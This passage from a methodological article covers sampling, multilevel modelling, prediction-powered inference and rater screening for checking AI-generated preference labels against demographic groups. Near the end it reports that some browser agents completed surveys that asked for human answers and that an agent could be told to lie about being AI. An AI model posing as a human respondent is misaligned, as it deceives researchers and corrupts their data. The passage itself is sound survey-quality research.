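$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_h W_h^2 / n_h}$$

For the equal split, this is 1 / (0.81/500 + 0.01/500), or about 610. The table compares three ways to divide the raters, assuming the labels match 70% of M and 30% of N and each person makes one judgment.

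| Raters from M | Raters from N | Standard error for N | Standard error of the gap | Effective sample for the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 4.6 points | 4.8 points | 1,000 |
| 700 | 300 | 2.6 points | 3.2 points | 840 |
| 500 | 500 | 2.0 points | 2.9 points | 610 |

Moving 200 raters from group M to group N, starting from 900 in M and 100 in N, cuts the standard error of the gap between the groups by a third. Moving another 200 barely reduces it further and loses more precision in the population estimate than the first move did, so 700 in M and 300 in N is a better split for most purposes.

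Neyman allocation, the standard variance-based method, gives more raters to groups that are larger or more divided. If $S_h$ is the standard deviation of the outcome within a group, the group's quota is

$$n_h = n \times \frac{W_h S_h}{\sum_j W_j S_j}$$

This formula minimizes the error of the population estimate but does little for small groups. Opinion is as divided in M as in N, so the formula gives the same 900 and 100 raters as proportional allocation. If the labels matched 90% of M and only 50% of N, N would still get only 156 raters. To minimize the error of the gap between the groups instead, researchers can drop $W_h$ from the formula, which usually brings the quotas close to equal.

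$S_h$ is unknown before the ratings arrive, and estimating it from a model's confidence is risky. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using strata of items rather than people. Across 19 question-answering systems, the change in mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the automatic scorer was almost certain that the answers in one stratum were good, so the rule cut that stratum's quota from 25 human labels to five, although people had rejected 23% of the answers. If the strata were groups of people, the same mistake would take raters away from a group because a model was confidently wrong about it.

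With more groups, a minimum quota works better than equal group sizes. Suppose ten groups make up 50%, 20%, 10%, 5%, 5%, 3%, 3%, 2%, 1% and 1% of a population. Recruiting 100 people from each gives an effective sample of only 325 for estimates about the whole population. If researchers instead recruit 60 from each and divide the other 400 proportionally, the two smallest groups still have 64 raters each, and the effective sample rises to about 690.

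### How a multilevel model estimates a thin cell

Quotas can't fill 144 cells, so researchers who want estimates for narrow groups need a model that combines information across cells. For agreement with synthetic labels, a simple version with two attributes is

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{match}) = \alpha + \beta_{\text{race}} + \gamma_{\text{gender}} + \delta_{\text{race, gender}} + u_{\text{rater}} + v_{\text{item}}$$

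The logit puts probabilities on an unbounded scale, so the model can add effects together. For a Black woman, it adds the general effects of being Black and of being a woman to the overall level $\alpha$. The interaction term $\delta$ is whatever remains, such as a mismatch that affects Black women but neither Black men nor White women. The rater term allows one person to match the labels more often than others in the same cell, and the item term allows some items to be harder to label. Without the rater term, the model would count 50 judgments from one person as if they came from 50 people.

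The model borrows through its assumption about the interaction terms. It treats them as draws from a bell curve centered on zero, and estimates the width of the curve from all the cells together. A cell's estimate is then a weighted average of its own raters' agreement rate and the rate that its race and gender would predict separately. The weight on the cell's own raters is roughly

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

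where $n$ is the number of raters in the cell, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between raters and $\tau$ is the standard deviation between cells. *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020) lists the same three quantities as the ones that determine how far an estimate moves.

For example, suppose the labels match 50% of the choices made by a cell's raters, but data from the rest of the panel give a prediction of 70%. Each rater makes 50 judgments, individual agreement rates within a cell have a standard deviation of 11.5 points, and $\tau$ is 5 points. With four raters in the cell, $w$ is 0.43 and the estimate is 61%. With 40 raters, $w$ is 0.88 and the estimate is 52%.

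Poststratification then averages the cells' estimated agreement rates, weighting each cell by its share of the group in the population. If $\pi_c$ is a cell's share and $y_c$ is its estimated agreement rate, the group's rate is $\sum_c \pi_c y_c$. Suppose the labels match 60% of choices by young Black women, 70% by middle-aged Black women and 80% by older Black women. A panel with equal numbers at each age would average 70%. If the three age groups make up 25%, 35% and 40% of Black women in the population, the poststratified rate is 71.5%.

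*Bounding MrP* (2026) points out that poststratification uses the full joint distribution of the attributes. Researchers need to know, for example, how many Black women under 30 didn't go to college, which they can't get from separate totals for race, gender, age and education. Censuses rarely provide joint counts that include political views or dialect. Poststratification also assumes that the raters in each cell represent the people in it, and *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019) warns that the method is "no silver bullet" for this reason. If the only older Black women on a panel are people who do online surveys, weighting them more heavily doesn't make them typical of older Black women.

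A badly unbalanced sample can give some respondents a negative weight, meaning that higher answers from them would lower the overall estimate. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) calculates how much each respondent effectively counts in the final estimate. In its analysis of name changes at marriage, the subgroup with the largest imbalance between sample and population had a negative weight.

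### What Homan and colleagues found at the intersections

The main application of these models to chatbot ratings is Homan and colleagues' study of the DICES conversations. In it, 252 raters in the US and India rated 1,340 conversations as safe, unsure or unsafe. The researchers predicted these ratings rather than agreement with a model's labels, but the same structure works for both.

They began with a model that had only rater and conversation terms, added demographic effects, and then added interactions between race and the other attributes. They fitted these to all the ratings and to the ratings of conversations whose severity experts had graded. In some versions, raters could also differ in how strongly they reacted to severity. (The paper's text counts seven models, but its results list eight.)

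The table gives the main intersectional estimates. Each estimate is the extra effect of a combination, compared with White raters, beyond the separate effects of its parts. Values above 1 mean more ratings toward "unsafe". Each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model is right.

| Combination | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| East Asian women | 0.465 | 0.232 to 0.928 |
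| South Asian women | 1.564 | 0.873 to 2.826 |
| Indigenous raters, as severity increases | 1.254 | 1.028 to 1.534 |
| Indigenous raters with a high-school education or less | 3.115 | 0.794 to 15.705 |

(Homan and colleagues call these odds ratios. They describe a probit model, for which that isn't quite accurate, but 1 still means no effect.)

Of the two results for women, the one for East Asian women is clearer. The paper describes them as 53.5% less likely than White men to rate conversations unsafe, but this figure uses only the interaction term. Including the separate terms for race (0.874) and gender (1.274) gives 0.52, which leads to a similar conclusion. For South Asian women, the interval includes 1, although the estimated probability that the effect is positive is 94%. None of the models includes a term for country, so some of the apparent effect of being South Asian may come from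 living in India.

Homan and colleagues conclude that race matters strongly at its intersections but not by itself. Their simpler model, without interactions, doesn't support the claim about race by itself. Its estimates are 3.08 for South Asian raters (2.17 to 4.39), 2.27 for Indigenous raters (1.24 to 4.23) and 0.53 for East Asian raters (0.36 to 0.77), and all three intervals exclude 1. In a model with interactions, the race terms describe only people in the reference categories, such as men with a college degree, so a small race term doesn't mean that race has little effect on average.

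Adding interactions also barely improved predictions. On the conversations with severity grades, it raised the score for predicting new ratings by 4 to 6 points, compared with about 38 points for letting individual raters differ in their sensitivity to severity. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that the models with and without interactions predict about equally well, but they value the interactions for the detail they add.

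The findings about Indigenous raters come from only ten people. The model estimates that their chance of calling a conversation unsafe rises from 20% for conversations experts consider benign to 53% for those they consider extreme, compared with a rise of 11 points for White raters. The interval for this result only just excludes 1. The education result is much weaker, since its interval runs from a modest decrease to nearly a sixteenfold increase. About 20% of all raters had a high-school education or less, so if the Indigenous raters were typical of the panel, the "staggering" effect the paper reports comes from about two people. The category also combines American Indian, Alaska Native, Mexican Indigenous, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander raters, and ten people can't represent all of these groups.

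Ten people who each judge hundreds of conversations produce thousands of ratings, which a simpler analysis might have treated as strong evidence. The model's wide intervals are a strength because they reflect how few people gave those ratings. The estimates are too uncertain to guide how a chatbot should treat Indigenous people, which is a good reason to recruit more Indigenous raters.

### When borrowing hides the disagreement

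Homan and colleagues used weak assumptions about the demographic effects, so their estimates for cells with few people drew little on data from other cells. A model that draws more on other cells gives narrower intervals, but it can also remove the disagreement the panel was meant to find.

In the earlier example, four raters matched the labels 50% of the time in a cell where the rest of the panel predicted 70%. Suppose the labels fit nearly every other cell about as well as predicted, so the model estimates that cells differ by only 2 points instead of 5. The weight on the four raters then falls from 0.43 to 0.11, and the cell's estimate rises to 68%, with an interval from about 64% to 72%. If the true rate is 50%, the estimate shows a 2-point shortfall instead of the real 20-point one, and the interval excludes the true rate. Even with 40 raters in the cell matching the labels 50% of the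 time, the estimate would be 59%.

This is most likely to happen when one small group differs from all the others, because the model uses the well-served cells to estimate how much groups differ. *Treatment effect estimation with Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2021) found a similar problem in groups as small as 1.3% of the population. Tree-based methods with default settings pulled their estimates too close together, making them the most biased and least variable of the methods tested. A multilevel regression in the same comparison had well-calibrated intervals, so the problem depends on the model.

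Researchers can limit the bias from shrinkage by estimating each group that has its own quota from that group's ratings alone, and borrowing data from other groups only for the intersections. They should also publish each cell's raw agreement rate and number of raters beside the model's estimate. A large difference between the raw rate and the estimate is a reason to recruit more people from that cell.

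Before recruiting, researchers can run a simulation to see whether the model would miss a gap between cells. They generate artificial ratings in which the labels fit one cell 20 points worse than the others, fit the model to those ratings, and check how often it detects the gap. If the model usually estimates the gap at only 2 or 3 points, the plan can't be relied on to detect labels that fit that cell poorly.

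### Stretching human ratings with synthetic ones

Prediction-powered inference supplements a group's ratings with a model's predictions, rather than with other people's ratings as multilevel models do, and still treats human ratings as the standard. Suppose a model predicts how a group would rate 10,000 responses for harm, and its average prediction is 0.40. Members of the group then rate 300 of these responses, giving an average of 0.46 where the model predicted 0.41. The model's predictions were 0.05 too low on average for those 300, so the corrected average for all 10,000 is 0.45.

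Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, describe a version that adjusts how much the predictions count. If $f_i$ is the prediction for item $i$ and $y_i$ the human rating, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{\text{all items}} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{rated items}} (y_i - \lambda f_i)$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the calculation above, and setting it to 0 uses only the human ratings. Any fixed value gives an unbiased estimate even if the model's predictions are bad, whereas a simulated panel would carry the model's errors into the estimate.

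The benefit depends on the correlation $r$ between the predictions and the group's ratings. With many unrated items and the best $\lambda$, $n$ human ratings give an estimate as precise as $n/(1-r^2)$ human ratings would without predictions. The table shows this for 300 ratings, assuming the predictions vary as much as the ratings.

| Correlation with the group's ratings | Equivalent ratings, best $\lambda$ | Equivalent ratings, $\lambda$ = 1 |
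|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 588 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 300 |
| 0.2 | 313 | 188 |
| 0 | 300 | 150 |

The method therefore saves the most ratings in groups whose judgments the model already predicts well. The correction removes constant errors, such as rating everything too low. But if the model can't predict which responses a group will dislike, that group needs almost as many human ratings as it would without the method.

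Using one $\lambda$ for everyone could make estimates for a minority less precise. Suppose the correlation is 0.7 for the majority and 0.1 for a small group. A $\lambda$ of 0.7 suits the majority, but in the small group it would reduce the precision of 300 ratings to that of about 222. Researchers should estimate $\lambda$ separately for each group, or set it to zero where a group has too few ratings to estimate it.

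Fisch and colleagues propose a stratified method that does this for sets of items. They divided items into ten strata by the model's predictions, used a separate $\lambda$ in each, and collected more human ratings where they expected larger errors. On a dataset of multilingual summaries, 300 ratings with the method gave about the same precision as 600 without it.

Much of such a gain may come from the stratified sampling. Liu and colleagues sorted items from three preference datasets into ten bins by an automatic judge's score and sampled proportionally from each. This alone reduced the squared error by 7% to 38%. The best possible linear correction then removed only another 1% to 3.5%. When labels are limited, using many narrow bins can also leave too few labels in each. With 100 labels and 40 strata, 30 strata got only two labels each, and using half as many bins per task worked better.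 For a small group, sorting items into a few bins and averaging the human ratings is probably enough.

The possible gain is smaller for pairwise choices than a doubling suggests. Suppose a group prefers the longer response by 70 to 30 on half the items and the shorter one by 70 to 30 on the rest. Even a model that predicted these shares exactly could not predict which individuals dissent. Its predictions would have a correlation of 0.4 with individual choices, so combining them with 300 ratings would be about as informative as collecting 357 ratings. Predictions also can't show whether the 20 people recruited from a group are typical of it, so the method can reduce the number of ratings needed from each person but not the number of people needed.

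### How many people is a model worth?

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2026) expresses a model's accuracy as an "effective human sample size". The paper treats the model as if it contained a hidden group of real people and each answer came from one of them at random. If the group has 50 members, asking the model 10,000 times gives a very precise estimate of what those 50 people think, but no more information about everyone else.

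To estimate the size of this group, they use questions that real people have already answered. For each question, they build confidence intervals from increasing numbers of simulated answers. The intervals get narrower as the number grows, and eventually miss the real average too often. The effective sample size is the largest number of simulated answers for which the intervals still contain the real average often enough, divided by a factor they use to widen the intervals.

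On 385 questions about American public opinion, GPT-4o did best of the eight models, equivalent to about 58 people. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to simulate students' mistakes, every model was equivalent to about 20 people or fewer. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may score differently.

The number of raters a model is worth falls with the square of its error, as in the earlier comparison between a biased model and a few raters. On evenly divided questions, a model that is typically off by 5 percentage points for a majority and 20 for a minority is worth about 100 majority raters but only about six minority raters. The same model can therefore look like a useful supplement overall and be almost worthless for the group with too few raters.

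A developer can't treat 58 simulated people as recruited panel members, because the model's errors may all be in the same direction. Calculating that number for a small group also requires real answers from the group. The opinion questions each had at least 400 respondents, but a random panel of 1,000 would include only about 20 people from a group that makes up 2% of the population.

### When to report "not measurable"

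Before collecting ratings, researchers should decide how precise an estimate has to be, and they should report "not measurable" for any cell whose estimate is less precise than that. The required precision depends on the smallest gap that would matter. The table shows the margin of error for a cell with an agreement rate of about 70%, assuming that each rater makes 50 judgments and that the intraclass correlation is 0.20, the cautious value used for planning.

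| Raters in the cell | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 4 | ± 34 points |
| 10 | ± 15 points |
| 20 | ± 10 points |
| 50 | ± 6 points |

If a developer cares about differences of 10 points, each cell needs about 20 raters. A random panel of 1,000 would barely include that many from a group that makes up 2% of the population, and would include too few of the group's women or young people. A multilevel model may give narrower intervals for those smaller cells. Researchers should rely on its estimates only if they stay similar under different reasonable assumptions about how much cells differ, because otherwise the added precision comes from the assumptions.

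Some cells have no data, but software still produces estimates for them. For multiracial raters with "other" education, Homan and colleagues report an estimate of 1.000 with an interval from 0.036 to 23.3. This is almost certainly because the panel had no such raters, so the model returned its starting assumption. In a table without intervals, that 1.000 would look like proof of no difference.

Merging small cells helps only if the combined group is a meaningful category. Homan and colleagues put four Middle Eastern or North African raters, two who gave no race and one who chose "other" into a single category, partly to protect their anonymity. They estimated that this group was 2.6 times as likely as White raters not to choose "safe", and they call the difference robust, although the interval (0.89 to 8.28) includes 1. Nobody could recruit more members of that category or adjust a labeling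 model to suit it. Reporting "Middle Eastern and North African: not measurable, four raters" would be more useful, because the designers of the next panel would know whom to recruit.

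## How can real disagreement be told from poor data?

The number of raters in a small cell also depends on how many people the researchers remove. Some raters click without reading, and researchers usually drop them before analysis. But people who click at random and people who sincerely disagree with the majority both agree less with other raters, so removing people for low agreement can remove the dissent that a panel is meant to measure. Checking raters against facts and against their own earlier answers is safer. Researchers also have to watch for raters who get their answers from AI, because those answers make synthetic labels look better than they are.

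### The 19 raters removed from DICES-350

DICES-350 began with 123 raters. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously quickly or giving every conversation the same label. To find raters who rushed, they calculated how often each one took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time of two minutes per conversation. A quarter is 30 seconds, which is very little time to read a conversation and answer 16 questions.

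Subtracting the published counts after removal from those before gives the number removed from each group.

| Group | Recruited | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| Latino | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |

The fact that no Latino raters were removed is only weak evidence that removals were uneven across ethnic groups. If removal were unrelated to ethnicity, there would be about a 9% chance that at least one of the five groups lost no raters, and a test across all five gives a p-value of about 0.28. The evidence for a difference between men and women is stronger (p ≈ 0.03), but it would not be statistically significant after correcting for tests on race, gender and age.

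These numbers are also too small to show that the removals were fair. The 95% confidence interval for the removal rate among Black raters runs from 8% to 40%. Removals could change a result. If synthetic labels matched 60% of the choices of the 23 Black raters who stayed and 30% of the choices of the six who were removed, agreement would be 60% without the six and 54% with them. Researchers should report both figures and how many raters they removed from each stratum.

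Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to separate sincere differences in belief from rater error, poor task design and bad items.

### Filters based on agreement

Homan and colleagues, who analyzed both DICES datasets together, flagged raters who disagreed with others at an anomalously high rate, repeatedly gave the same response, or took an unusually short or long time. They then inspected each flagged rater's answers by hand and excluded 31 people. Both papers end up with 104 raters for the 350 conversations, so they probably describe the same removals, and disagreement may have contributed to some of the 19.

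The manual inspection does protect annotators who disagree, since nobody was excluded for disagreement alone. But the inspectors still had to judge whether an unusual pattern looked sincere, and they may be more likely to think so when they recognize the views behind it.

An automatic cutoff would be much worse. Suppose the two groups in the nine-to-one population have opposite 70–30 majorities on all 50 items, and researchers drop anyone who matches the panel's majority on fewer than 25. This would remove 99.8% of group N and 0.1% of group M, but only 44% of people who tossed a coin for every answer. Pooled agreement with the labels would rise from 66% to about 70%, so the data would look cleaner. If the groups' majorities differed on only a quarter of the items, the cutoff would remove about 5% of N, still roughly 50 times the share of M it would remove.

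Pandita and colleagues tried this kind of filter on real ratings. They used CrowdTruth, a method that scores raters partly by how much they agree with others, and removed everyone who scored below 0.1. On the YouTube comments, the filter removed nine Republicans, eight Democrats and eight Independents. On a second dataset, of toxic comments, it removed 12 Republicans, three Democrats and two Independents.

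In the second dataset, at most five people rated each batch of comments, so the method compared each person with no more than four others. A Republican in a batch with four Democrats could score badly just by answering as other Republicans would. Unequal numbers of participants from each party may also explain some of the imbalance.

Before filtering, Republicans agreed with each other least on the toxic comments, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.185, compared with 0.283 for Democrats and 0.292 for Independents. After filtering, they agreed most, at 0.307, while alpha for the other two groups hardly changed. The 12 Republicans removed may have been careless, or they may have held views that other Republicans didn't share. The higher alpha doesn't show which, because removing the people who agree least raises agreement in either case. Pandita and colleagues describe CrowdTruth as "designed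 to dissolve disagreements".

### Asking the same person twice

Researchers can test whether people agree with themselves by showing them some of the pairs a second time, ideally on another day and with the two responses in the opposite order. Someone with an unpopular but stable preference will usually choose the same response again, while someone who clicks at random will do so only half the time. This check isn't possible with DICES-350, because each person rated each conversation once.

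Repeats also allow a correction when one group answers less consistently than another. Suppose each answer has a probability $e$ of being the opposite of what the person really prefers. A person gives the same answer twice by being right both times or wrong both times, so the repeat rate is

$$r = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

If the labels match a share $a$ of the group's real preferences, they match a share $a(1-e) + (1-a)e$ of its recorded answers. Combining the two equations gives

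$$a = 0.5 + \frac{a_{\text{observed}} - 0.5}{\sqrt{2r - 1}}$$

The table applies this to three imaginary groups.

| Group | Observed agreement with labels | Same answer on repeats | Implied error rate | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 66% | 82% | 10% | 70% |
| Y | 62% | 68% | 20% | 70% |
| Z | 38% | 82% | 10% | 35% |

The labels' measured fit is four points lower for Y than for X entirely because Y's answers are less consistent. Z's disagreement with the labels is real, and correcting for errors makes it slightly larger.

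The correction assumes that errors are independent and equally likely in both directions. People who remember their first answer, or who always pick the longer response to save effort, will look too consistent. People may also answer inconsistently because they find two responses equally good, and letting them answer "no preference" helps distinguish this from carelessness.

Ten repeated pairs per person are enough to estimate a group's consistency, since 50 people would provide 500 repeated pairs. They are too few to judge one person, because someone who answers by coin toss will match on at least eight of the ten about 5% of the time. Researchers should therefore check a person's other answers before removing that person for a low repeat rate.

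### Facts, response times and reasons

Attention checks work best when the answer doesn't depend on anyone's values, as with "Which response mentions a train?" A question like "Which response is offensive?" may not have one correct answer for everyone, even if nearly everyone in the pilot agreed. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, chose their test questions from items on which at least three-quarters of earlier annotators had agreed. That is reasonable for checking whether people understood a labeling scheme, but in a preference panel it would exclude people for disagreeing with the majority.

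Researchers should compare each person's response time with the median for their language group. Suppose the median is 120 seconds for people reading in their first language and 200 seconds for people reading in their second. A lower cutoff of 60 seconds, half the first-language median, would miss a second-language reader who rushed through in 70 seconds. An upper cutoff of 240 seconds, twice that median, would flag many second-language readers who were only reading carefully. Researchers should also allow for long items and small screens.

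Written reasons can show that a rater read the item. If a rater picks an unpopular response because "the other one talks down to her", the disagreement is probably sincere. Whoever checks the reasons should judge only whether they refer to the item, without knowing the rater's group or whether the choice matched the synthetic label. One sentence each on five or six items is enough. Raters should be able to write in the language they know best, so the check doesn't test their writing skill.

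None of these checks is reliable alone. It is reasonable to remove a panelist only if they fail at least two different kinds of check, and to set this rule before looking at how well anyone agrees with the labels.

### People whom online panels miss

Filtering can't make up for people who never joined. The PRISM sample is disproportionately White, Western and educated, and includes only English speakers. Kirk and colleagues found that outside the US and UK, Prolific's workers were mostly in Europe and North America. A country needed only two eligible workers to get its own study, which shows how few some countries had.

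Quotas set how many people a panel includes from each group, but not which members of the group volunteer. Suppose 10% of people over 65 would join an online panel, and the synthetic labels match 75% of their choices but 55% of the choices of everyone else over 65. The labels then match 57% of choices across the whole age group, but an online panel would give an estimate of about 75%, however many volunteers it included.

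This is a particular concern for studies of AI. In late 2023, 84% of PRISM participants had used a language model, directly or inside another product, and only 10% were not at all familiar with language models. The general public probably had less experience at the time.

Subject matter can also deter people from taking part. Aroyo and colleagues warned raters before they signed up that the conversations might be offensive. The warning is necessary, but the people most hurt by such content may be the most likely to decline. Researchers can recruit part of a stratum by phone, by mail or through community groups, then compare those recruits' answers with online volunteers' answers on the same items.

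Some respondents also lie about who they are. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes people trading worker accounts online and foreign respondents with little English whose answers look like a bot's.

False claims of group membership distort results most in small groups. Suppose a platform has 10,000 members, of whom 200 belong to some group, and 1% of the others claim to belong to it for the money. The stratum then has 200 real members and 98 impostors. If the labels match 50% of the real members' choices and 70% of the impostors', the measured match rate is about 57%. Researchers can reduce false claims by not advertising which groups are eligible and by comparing answers with the profile the platform already holds. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* also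 suggests consistency checks, such as comparing people's ages with how long they say they have lived at their address.

### Raters who answer with AI

A rater who asks a chatbot which response is better adds a synthetic label to the human panel's data. Schroeder and colleagues found that a model's suggestions can strongly influence people's labels. They asked 410 annotators to label quotes from community conversations by theme, and showed some of them GPT-4's suggested labels. Of the labels GPT-4 suggested, 40% were chosen by a majority of the annotators who didn't see the suggestions, compared with 81% to 87% among those who did, depending on how the suggestions appeared on screen.

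The model's average F1 score rose accordingly from 0.47 to 0.79, although the model had not changed. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that people also chose with the share of people's labels that the model also produced.

Raters who use a chatbot can inflate a panel's agreement with synthetic labels even if a different model made the labels. Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels but only 0.44 against unassisted people, so a panel whose raters used one of these models could easily make the other's labels look more accurate than they are.

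The table shows what happens in the nine-to-one population if 10% of each group's raters are unreliable and the raters' chatbots agree with the synthetic labels 90% of the time.

| Raters | Agreement for M | Agreement for N | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sincere | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| 10% click at random | 68% | 32% | 36 points |
| 10% use a chatbot | 72% | 36% | 36 points |

Random clicking and AI answers both make the gap between the groups look smaller than it is. Random clicking pulls every group's agreement with the labels toward 50%. AI answers raise agreement in both groups, but most in N, because its members disagree with the labels most.

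### How common is it?

Estimates of AI use in surveys vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who use AI to help with answers, agents that complete a survey after someone gives them the link, and agents that operate by themselves inside a managed panel. Evidence that an agent can complete a survey doesn't show that many panel respondents are agents.

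Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured suspected AI use by running the same five-minute survey on Prolific and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. They flagged participants who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it, which came to 8% on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. Each platform had only about 50 participants, so the 95% interval for Prolific runs from 2% to 19%. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI.

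*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for AI agents. It detected them in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. Most detections looked more like old-fashioned scripted bots than language models. Differences in the quality of human answers mattered several times more than AI did.

Prolific funded that study, built its detector and employs its lead author. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the detector caught all 125 AI-completed test surveys and wrongly flagged none of 124 human ones. But those 125 came from only five AI agents, and the political scientist Sean Westwood objects that outside researchers can't check the tool.

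*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports more worrying figures. The share of participants who failed its AI tests ranged from 6% to 41% across seven platforms, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some who failed may have been inattentive people or people using AI for help, but the range suggests the choice of platform matters a great deal. A developer should run its own checks on the platform it plans to use, since these figures could change within months.

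### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

Speed limits don't catch AI users. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the people they suspected took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. Other results were mixed:

| Safeguard | Result in Xu and Malkin's tests |
|---|---|
| Asking people not to use AI | Suspected use on Prolific fell from 8% to 0%, but the difference wasn't significant |
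| Blocking copy and paste | At least 27.5% on Mechanical Turk may still have used AI, and 29% gave useless answers |
| Asking afterwards whether people used AI | 39% on Mechanical Turk said yes, but nobody on Prolific did, including those flagged for pasting |
| Asking for the shape of a red ball | 80% of suspected AI users said "sphere" or "spherical", while 69% of others said "round" or "circle" |

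The red-ball question gives only a hint, because many people would honestly call a ball a sphere. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) observed up to 45% of participants copying or pasting text. That figure is best read as an upper limit on AI use, because copying is also common among people who aren't using AI.

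Xu and Malkin also gave the survey to three browser agents, which can read and complete web pages by themselves. Gemini's refused every time. When the survey asked for authentic human answers, Claude's refused in all 30 attempts and Perplexity's completed the survey seven times. The agents that finished nearly always said they were AI when asked. It is therefore worth asking respondents not to use AI and asking at the end whether they are AI, although a determined cheat could tell an agent to lie.

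These tests can miss AI use in preference panels. Xu and Malkin's main signal is pasted text, but a rater who copies two responses into a chatbot only has to click A or B afterwards. Panels should also record when raters copy the items, and compare those raters' choices with everyone else's. The most convincing check is to have some members of each stratum rate the same items under supervision. If the synthetic labels match the online raters much better than the supervised ones, a likely reason is that some online raters used AI to answer.

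### Consent, pay and people in small cells

Logging participants' keystrokes and copying is a form of surveillance, so they should know about it before they agree to take part. Xu and Malkin told participants exactly what they would record. WU Vienna cautions that checks based on IP addresses may conflict with EU data protection rules.

If researchers withhold pay from people who disagree with the majority, raters will learn to guess what the majority prefers. Xu and Malkin paid everyone at a rate of $15 an hour, including those they suspected of using AI, and Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. A few unfair rejections could also shut a dissenting rater out of later studies that, like Xu and Malkin's, accept only people with approval rates above 98%.

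Small cells make it hard to keep raters anonymous. Homan and colleagues' table of participants lists one nonbinary person. If a public dataset keeps that category beside each rating, anyone who knows this person took part can look up all of their answers. PRISM attaches each person's ratings to a pseudonymous ID and a detailed profile, which can include religion, birthplace and a description of their values in their own words. Orlikowski and colleagues' model identified individual raters by their unusual combinations of attributes, and a coworker or relative could do the same.

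The DICES consent form lets Google keep and share de-identified data for any purpose, with no time limit. Removing names is not enough to protect raters' identities, however, because the only rater in a cell may still be identifiable. Consent forms should explain this risk in plain words.

Averages can also reveal individual raters' answers. If a report shows that four of ten Indigenous raters called a reply unsafe, and that three of the nine with college degrees did, a reader can subtract to learn that the only rater without a degree also called it unsafe.

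Researchers can set a minimum cell size for publishing results, such as ten people, and report smaller cells as "not measurable, fewer than ten raters". They can also withhold any figure that would let readers work out a hidden one by subtraction. They can publish ratings with broad categories and give the detailed profiles only to researchers who agree not to identify anyone.

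## When has a synthetic labeler passed?

Once researchers have ratings they trust, they have to decide whether the labeler (a model with a particular prompt and settings) is good enough for each group. A reasonable standard is that, in every group the labels are supposed to serve, the data rule out any loss of agreement larger than a margin the researchers fixed in advance. A labeler doesn't meet this standard just because researchers find no significant difference between groups, or because it passes a test on all raters together.

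### Why "no significant difference" proves little

Suppose the labels match 30 of 40 choices by members of group M and 24 of 40 by members of group N. The gap is 15 points, but with so few judgments it isn't significant (p ≈ 0.15). The 95% confidence interval runs from 5 points in N's favor to 35 points against it. If the labels matched 75% of M's choices and 65% of N's across the full groups, a study of this size would fail to detect the 10-point gap about 84% of the time. A developer who treated "not significant" as a pass could therefore improve its chances of passing by recruiting fewer people.

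A non-inferiority test reverses the usual burden of proof by starting from the assumption that the loss is at least as large as the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss the researchers will accept. The labels pass only if the data make that assumption implausible. At a one-sided 5% level, this means the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for the loss must be below the margin.

An equivalence test also sets a limit in the other direction, so the whole interval has to fit between minus and plus the margin. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) used one to check whether a model could replace a person in a group of annotators without changing the group's Krippendorff's alpha by more than a tolerated amount. The model passed on movie ratings (p = 0.004) but not on judging political statements (p = 0.155). In this kind of test, a low p-value is a pass, and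 a high one means only that the researchers couldn't show equivalence.

The table applies a 5-point margin to four imaginary results. A negative loss means that the labels fit N better.

| Judgments per group | Measured loss for N | 90% interval | Significant at 5%? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 points | −2 to 32 | No | Inconclusive |
| 930 | 1 point | −2.3 to 4.3 | No | Passed |
| 930 | 9 points | 5.5 to 12.5 | Yes | Failed |
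| 5,000 | 2 points | 0.6 to 3.4 | Yes | Passed |

In the last row, the labels almost certainly fit N slightly worse, but the loss is small enough to accept.

### How many judgments does a pass require?

If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true agreement rates, $\delta$ is the margin and the true rates are equal, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta})^2\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{\delta^2}$$

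independent judgments. With 75% agreement, 80% power and a one-sided 5% level, a 5-point margin takes

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 0.375}{0.05^2} \approx 930$$

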